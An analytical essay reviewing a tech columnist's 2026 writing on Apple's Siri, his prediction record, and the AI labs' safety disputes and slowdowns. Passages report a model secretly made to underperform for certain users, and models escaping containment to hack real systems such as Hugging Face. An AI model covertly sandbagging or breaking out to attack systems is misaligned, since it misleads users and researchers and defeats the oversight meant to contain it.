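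Siegler took most of the facts in these columns from Bloomberg. In 2011 he had held the Kindle tablet himself, but on Siri he was interpreting other people's reporting. His years as an investor show in the passages about money, where he asks what each side can afford and what it already owes the other. In the November column he jokingly discloses his years at Google, writing that he has faith in the company, though "not because I worked there for a decade-plus, I swear", and adding that he was an Apple man the whole time he was there.

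### When Siri worked

Apple missed the spring 2026 date that Bloomberg had reported and demonstrated the new assistant, Siri AI, at its developer conference in June. The next day, in *Apple Wins Consumer AI By Default*, Siegler conceded that little in the demonstration was new. But he argued that most people do not want to seek out the best AI and will use whatever appears when they hold down a button on their phone. Siri could also read the screen and use personal information in ways that other companies' apps could not. He imagined iPhone owners using it for 80 percent of what they wanted from AI and going elsewhere for the rest.

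Siegler thought few rivals could stop this. OpenAI was turning towards business customers and Meta had no phone. He attached conditions, mainly that Siri had to work, and reminded readers that Apple had made much the same promises two years earlier. He also said that a rival could still change the outcome with a breakthrough in a consumer product.

Thompson was less enthusiastic about the same event. In Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand*, he judged that Apple had done quite well by the standards of June 2024. He also highlighted agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because a user could in theory give one a few seconds of instruction and get hours of work.

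In the autumn, Siegler (2026) raised a different worry in *AI's Mixed Messages • Siri AI's Potential Developer Problem*, that app developers might refuse to support the new Siri because so many of them had quarrelled with Apple. By 5 November, Siegler was writing in *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search* (2026) that Apple had "an actually working Siri" and that the next step was getting it to operate people's apps. Apple had just given developers a preview of the tools for this, which Six Colors' *Siri AI and iPhone apps are the cornerstones of Apple’s hardware strategy* (2026) described as fairly sophisticated, though developers may still not want to use them.

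Less than three weeks later, Siegler again considered Apple behind. Meta had released Muse, an assistant that acts without waiting to be asked, and OpenAI and Anthropic had followed with their own. Apple had only just advertised for someone to lead work on an equivalent, in a listing it quickly took down, and Bloomberg did not expect the product before late 2027. In *Jensen Returns • Where is the Siri AI Personal Agent?*, Siegler (2026) called this far too slow. He wrote that the new Siri was merely competent and that saying Apple had "caught up" had always been too generous.

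In June, Siegler himself had said that Apple had done exactly what it needed to catch up, and had credited it with showing an agent that ran entirely on a phone. Within about three months, the breakthrough he had warned about came from a company he had largely dismissed because it did not make phones. His June forecast could still come true, since he was imagining millions of people talking to Siri in 2027 and Apple still controls the button. But by November, being the default looked less decisive than he had assumed. He has argued since *Wake Up, Apple* in November 2024 that Apple releases things too slowly for a field that changes every few months, and that argument is holding up better.

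His coverage of Siri is also hard to reconcile with the old charge that he defends whatever Apple does. The November 2025 column begins "Siri sucks". His fondness for Apple shows more in how quickly a good demonstration restored his confidence.

### Keeping score

In his second post, Siegler said his main goal was to be right and promised to revisit his mistakes. His yearly predictions are the best test of that promise. He made ten on New Year's Eve in *10 Big Predictions for 2025* (2024) and said he would be happy if one came true. A year later, in *2025 Predictions Revisited* (2025), he graded all ten and had ChatGPT calculate his average, which was 2.96 out of 4. He called it a solid B.

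His best predictions were quite specific. He said the US government would not let the chipmaker Intel fail and named Lip-Bu Tan as its likely next chief executive. The government became Intel's largest shareholder and Tan got the job. He also expected Elon Musk to fall out with the White House and a buyer to emerge for the film and television company Warner Bros. Discovery. His worst prediction was the one he had been most sure of, that Apple would buy a significant AI company, and he gave himself a D+ for it. He also greatly underestimated OpenAI's valuation, which he expected to pass $200 billion. It did so in about a month and later reached $500 billion.

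Siegler graded himself generously. He predicted that the social network Threads would overtake X, formerly Twitter, and gave himself a C even though by most estimates it did not. He also predicted that Microsoft and OpenAI would either make up or break up, which is hard to get wrong. But he published the original wording beside every grade, so readers can grade the predictions themselves.

In *10 Big Predictions for 2026* (2025), Siegler said he would aim higher. He has not yet graded these predictions, but two have already failed. He thought Netflix, which had agreed to buy Warner Bros., would hold off a rival bid from Paramount Skydance, but Netflix withdrew in February. He also predicted that no major AI company would go public in the United States during the year. Anthropic did so in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

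His prediction that Apple's first folding phone would be a hit looks better. Delivery dates for the phone, named the iPhone Duo, slipped to late January 2027 on the day orders opened. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Inklings #030* that he could not tell whether demand was very high or supply very low. He had expected limited supply and little sales data by the end of the year, so the delay fits his prediction but does not prove it.

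Spyglass' *I Was Right*, a running list of Siegler's successful predictions, is much weaker evidence. It includes some impressive ones, such as a July 2024 suggestion that Paramount might try to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, 14 months before the first report of a bid. But it leaves out his misses, so it cannot show how often he is right, and it counts some doubtful cases. One entry counts the merger of Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI as a success, although Siegler thought Tesla the more likely partner in the post it quotes. Another counts the talks about an Apple investment in OpenAI, although Apple did not invest.

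He has admitted mistakes elsewhere. In November 2026 he wrote that Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, could not return until the company had spent months installing new directors. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, and Siegler told his readers the same day that he had been wrong.

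## What Siegler argues about OpenAI, Anthropic and the risks of AI

### An undefined word and a fight with the Pentagon

One of Siegler's oldest complaints about the AI companies is about the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI has long described AGI as its goal, and for years some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it, though nobody agreed on a definition. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, accusing it of putting profit ahead of humanity, Siegler titled his post "It Depends What the Meaning of the Acronym 'AGI' Is". He called another post, about Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model, "AGI Is Here and Will Never Be". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he still thought it insane that OpenAI and Microsoft had made the term a key part of their agreement.

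Siegler's worry about Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over differences of principle, was more about its judgement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the company after the two fell out over the military use of its models. In *When Knees Buckle, then Bend, then Break*, Siegler compared its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Theon Greyjoy, the boastful Game of Thrones character whom a captor breaks and renames Reek. Amodei had sent defiant messages on Slack, then given a painfully meek interview a few days later. Siegler thought Amodei had no choice about giving in, and that his mistake was "in thinking that he did". He may be right about who held the power, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic's objection was a good one.

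By June, Siegler saw public opinion turning against Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Heel Turn* (2026), he attributed this partly to the company's move from underdog to leader, which changes how people see any firm, and partly to its own mistakes. None of it looked nefarious to him, but he thought the company was completely unable to "read a room". His main example was the Fable model, which Anthropic had secretly made perform worse for people using it to improve their own AI models. Siegler understood the company's reasons. Rivals were training their products on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic no doubt also feared that bad actors would build dangerous models the same way. But he argued that academics and people who measure what models can do had legitimate reasons for similar work, and that a company trying to build a reputation for trust had chosen subterfuge.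 Anthropic later walked back the policy.

Siegler compared Anthropic to Anakin Skywalker, who joins the dark side in Star Wars to save his wife and doesn't think through what will follow. He preferred this comparison to a "heel turn", the moment in professional wrestling when a hero becomes a villain. He believed Anthropic's people were so sure of their good reasons that they could not see how others would react. The US government had just reportedly blocked foreign access to the company's most advanced models, and he thought Amodei's many essays on the dangers of AI had more or less invited this.

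Siegler described all this as a failure of "Comms 101 and Strategy 101", which seems too mild for the Fable case. A researcher testing the model could have got false results, and the harm would have been just as great if nobody had found out. The description fits the Pentagon dispute poorly for a different reason, since a company that refuses something on principle may know perfectly well that people will hate the decision. Siegler briefly considered that Anthropic foresaw some of the trouble and thought it was being clever, but he said little about the possibility that it foresaw the consequences and chose to accept them.

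Siegler returned to whether Anthropic's warnings were accurate in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, which he had published by August. He wrote that the mood had become so negative that it was worth asking a question nobody wanted to bother with any longer. By then, much of the public criticism was about the company's manners, which are a separate matter from the accuracy of its warnings.

### The caution flag

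In the summer of 2026 the leading labs appeared to slow down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published on 19 August, Siegler (2026) compared this to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Anthropic's Mythos models had shown new abilities in finding and exploiting security holes. Then models that were supposedly contained began hacking real systems. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back. OpenAI had also said it was pausing development on some models, which it called "pacing", while it worked through signs of misalignment, or behaviour that its developers don't intend. Some of the labs, or at least some of their employees, were already calling for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

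Siegler listed four possible explanations for the slowdown. The labs might want to keep competitors out, or they might be trying to control their spending before going public. They might have run out of computing capacity. They might also dislike what they were seeing, perhaps because they feared losing control of it. Siegler didn't choose between these explanations, but he called it a weird and potentially terrifying time.

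OpenAI paused after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was an OpenAI partner. A shortage of chips or money could slow a lab down in any month, so the timing suggests that OpenAI was alarmed, though it may have been alarmed about its reputation. The drawbridge theory fits a lab that lobbies for burdensome rules better than one that holds back its own product.

Siegler admitted that the racing comparison is imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement. In Formula 1, officials decide when the flag comes out and when it is safe to race again, while the labs were deciding both for themselves. Some proposals might have changed this, including a White House plan to vet the most capable models before wide release and a standards body suggested by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

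The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said that they could accept other companies leading at the frontier. Each company owned large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would profit whichever lab won. Siegler pointed out that it is easy for companies that are not at the frontier not to care about it. He thought Microsoft and Amazon wanted to direct customers to whichever model did the job at a reasonable price. But if the best model still mattered most, as it had until then, they would be relying on companies they did not control.

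On 31 August, Siegler (2026) asked in *OpenAI's Comeback • Hollywood's Ticket Disaster* whether OpenAI had paused partly to spoil Anthropic's share sale. Alex Heath had written in Time that executives found the decision painful, but that it might let OpenAI present itself as the lab that put safety first. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, would then have to explain whether it meant to keep racing. Siegler conceded that his suggestion might be too cynical, but recalled that OpenAI had been "slippery" before, linking to one of his posts about Stargate. He added that both things could be true.

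They could, but he had shown only that OpenAI stood to gain. Heath's question was a good one whatever OpenAI's motive, and Anthropic later answered it in its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, because it thought most of the measures were useless unless the whole industry joined in.

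The caution did not last long. On 2 September, Siegler (2026), in *Back to the Frontier AI Races • Netflix Out-YouTubes YouTube*, announced that the flags "have been lifted". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models that week, which Siegler (2026), in *Inklings #025*, called "obviously not a coincidence". The releases suggest that the labs were watching each other, but they are weaker evidence of whether the pause was sincere. Heath had described OpenAI as holding back the training run expected to produce its next big jump in ability, and a lab can release a finished model while it delays training the next one.

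### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, while calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler responded on 3 September that AGI had become a marketing term and Brockman was treating it as one. He said OpenAI could use the word freely because it no longer had a contract that depended on it. He found this flippant and a bit disappointing, and joked that AGI was here and his computer still could not get his mother home from the airport. He predicted that headlines would repeat Brockman's words, people would expect the world to change overnight, and the backlash against AI would grow when it didn't.

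The joke shows only that useful products lag behind the models, since booking a ride depends on access to accounts and other companies' systems as much as on intelligence. Siegler made a better point about a statement by Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Siegler considered this far more important than any announcement about AGI, because it was a step towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He called that prospect equal parts exciting and terrifying.

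Siegler was right to move the argument from AGI to RSI. Whether a model counts as AGI depends on the definition, but outsiders could in principle measure how much of a lab's research its models do and whether that share is growing. RSI also matters commercially. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic made "closing the loop", its phrase for RSI, the core of the business plan in its prospectus and warned that it would lose to its rivals without RSI.

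### Does anybody know?

On 8 September, Siegler complained that the labs' messages contradicted each other. The labs promised a bright future and warned of rogue agents, then offered their own technology as the cure. The same day, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared thread about the dangers of AI, and departing staff elsewhere posted similar warnings. A week later Siegler wrote his fullest statement on extinction, *AI's "No Fate" Future* (2026). The title refers to *Terminator 2*, in which the future is not fixed. He wrote that his family kept messaging him about the subject, and that President Trump had called in to a technology conference to calm people down. Siegler thought the call had the opposite effect.

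He answered that AI might or might not kill us, and that "no one actually knows". He said this as an outside observer who looks for the simplest explanation. He is outside the labs, but his years as an investor make him hardly an outsider to the industry. He then considered what might bias each of the people making confident claims.

Siegler began with the lab employees who say their own work will kill everyone. He described them as largely junior, though his argument did not depend on that, and said a quick look often revealed ties to the Rationalists, a community, much of it online, that is devoted to clear reasoning and has worried about AI for a couple of decades. He argued that its members chose to work in AI because they hoped to prevent a disaster, so it is no surprise that they now see one coming. He insisted twice that he was not calling them wrong.

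Siegler's advice to look at people's histories is reasonable up to a point, because a person's background can affect how informative their warning is, even though it can't make the warning false. If a researcher joined a lab already convinced that AI would end in catastrophe, and would have said so whatever they found there, their resignation letter contains little information about the lab. The same letter from a colleague who had arrived sceptical would be more informative. But the advice doesn't address the argument itself, and Siegler notes that fears about RSI are much older than the Rationalists. It also doesn't explain the timing. These people had held their beliefs for years while working in the field, so something made them leave in September 2026. It may have been what they saw at work, or they may have been following one another.

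"Largely junior" is harder to assess. Coxon fits the description. The journalist Tenbarge (2026) pointed out in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon had reportedly spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or a few months at most. Someone that new may not have seen much. But the people at the top were worried too. In Siegler's own post, Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, all call for a slowdown or a pause. They did not predict that everyone would die, so Siegler's description may hold for the most extreme statements. That doesn't mean concern fades with experience. In November, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Senior staff also have more money and influence to lose by resigning, so their silence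 is weak evidence that they are calm.

Siegler called the executives "the real problem" because they made the doomsday claims more credible by neither repeating nor rejecting them. He expected this of Amodei, but Altman surprised him. He wondered whether Altman was asking for a slowdown because it would suit the labs already in front. Siegler hoped this was too cynical but said it could not be completely discounted. His main explanation was still that nobody knew what would happen as RSI came closer.

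Tenbarge went much further, presenting the panic as a campaign by billionaires to profit from it. This view contains two theories that need different evidence. One is that frightening talk advertises how powerful the product is, and the other is that a slowdown protects the leaders from competition. Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test of the first, because a company that believed fear attracted money would have emphasized the dangers to investors. After the prospectus leaked in late September, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Apocalyptic S-1 • Meta Enterprise* that the offering might be the strangest in history, "shrouded in doom but perhaps not gloom". But Mowshowitz found that in the version filed in October, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and tried to sound like a normal company.

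The two men were probably judging the document by different standards. Any mention of human extinction is startling in a prospectus, but this one was mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders had been saying for years. If Mowshowitz is right, the company played down the danger when it was asking for money, which counts against the theory that fear is a sales pitch. It does fit Siegler's complaint about mixed messages, since Anthropic seems to have chosen its tone to suit the audience. None of this rules out the second theory. A slowdown could help the leading labs and also be necessary. Siegler partly allows for self-interest as a motive, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

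Siegler questioned the sceptics too. Yann LeCun, one of the "Godfathers of AI", called the whole thing "bullshit". LeCun has long believed that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are too rudimentary to lead to AGI, and Siegler counted this as a bias. Siegler wrote that LeCun did not know either, and that the technology had already gone further than many people thought possible. Bill Gates was among the worried, but Siegler saw nothing in his background that made him especially suited to predict this future.

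Siegler treats LeCun and the Rationalists alike, which lets him avoid both arguments. LeCun makes a technical claim about what these models can learn, and their later performance is evidence for or against it. Siegler touches on this when he says how far the models have come, which is a better reply than calling LeCun biased. He could also have cited the hacking incidents from his August column, in which models did real damage whether or not they were AGI. Language models could therefore be unsafe even if LeCun is right about their limits.

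Siegler suggested that people terrified by the reports should perhaps take comfort in the thought that nobody knows what will happen, since the range of possible outcomes is nearly infinite. This is good advice for a reader who had concluded from the resignation letters that death was close to certain, but a reader who had assumed there was no danger at all should be more worried after hearing it. The number of possible outcomes does not help much either, because it does not show how likely the worst ones are.

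Uncertainty is a poor reason for a lab to carry on as before. Extinction cannot be undone, so even a small chance of it would justify giving up a good deal to find out more. A pause has drawbacks too, such as delayed medicines or a lead for developers who refuse to join, and anyone arguing for one has to weigh them. Siegler came close to the case for caution. He wrote that reaching recursive self-improvement by accident could be bad or fine, and asked, "is that worth the risk?" He also read Hassabis's support for a pause as an admission that nobody knows where this is heading. On that reading, Hassabis, one of the most respected people in the field, was as uncertain as Siegler and decided that the uncertainty called for slowing down. The simplest explanation for such calls may be that the people making them think the danger is serious.

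### The share sale and a second round of pacing

In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, Siegler wrote mostly as a former investor would. When the prospectus became official, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Inklings #031* that it was "a pretty awkward time to go public", because money was leaving the big technology stocks. Google had just fallen by more than 10 percent, and Intel was down 30 percent that day. He wondered whether an early correction might leave room for a recovery before the sale. On the eve of the listing, in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*, Siegler (2026) pointed out that Amazon and Google held huge stakes in Anthropic, which was both their partner and their rival. Nvidia also held a large stake.

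*Inklings #034* (2026) puts the proceeds of the sale at $93.5 billion after the banks used their option on extra shares, and at just under $120 billion including what Siegler called the Big Tech "sidecar" sales. He noted that OpenAI had raised slightly more, $122 billion, in a private round earlier in the year.

The argument about slowing down returned at the end of November, when Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The next day, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Google is Back (Again) • Newsletters Are Dead (Again) • "Pacing" the Frontier (Again)* that the labs were "pacing" the frontier just a few months after "the last caution lap".

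His weariness is understandable, since he had declared the August flags lifted after two weeks. But OpenAI's proposal would supply some of what was missing in August, when each lab decided for itself when to slow down and when to start again. An agreement with conditions for each step would at least give outsiders terms to hold the labs to, provided the labs sign it and someone else judges whether the safeguards are good enough.
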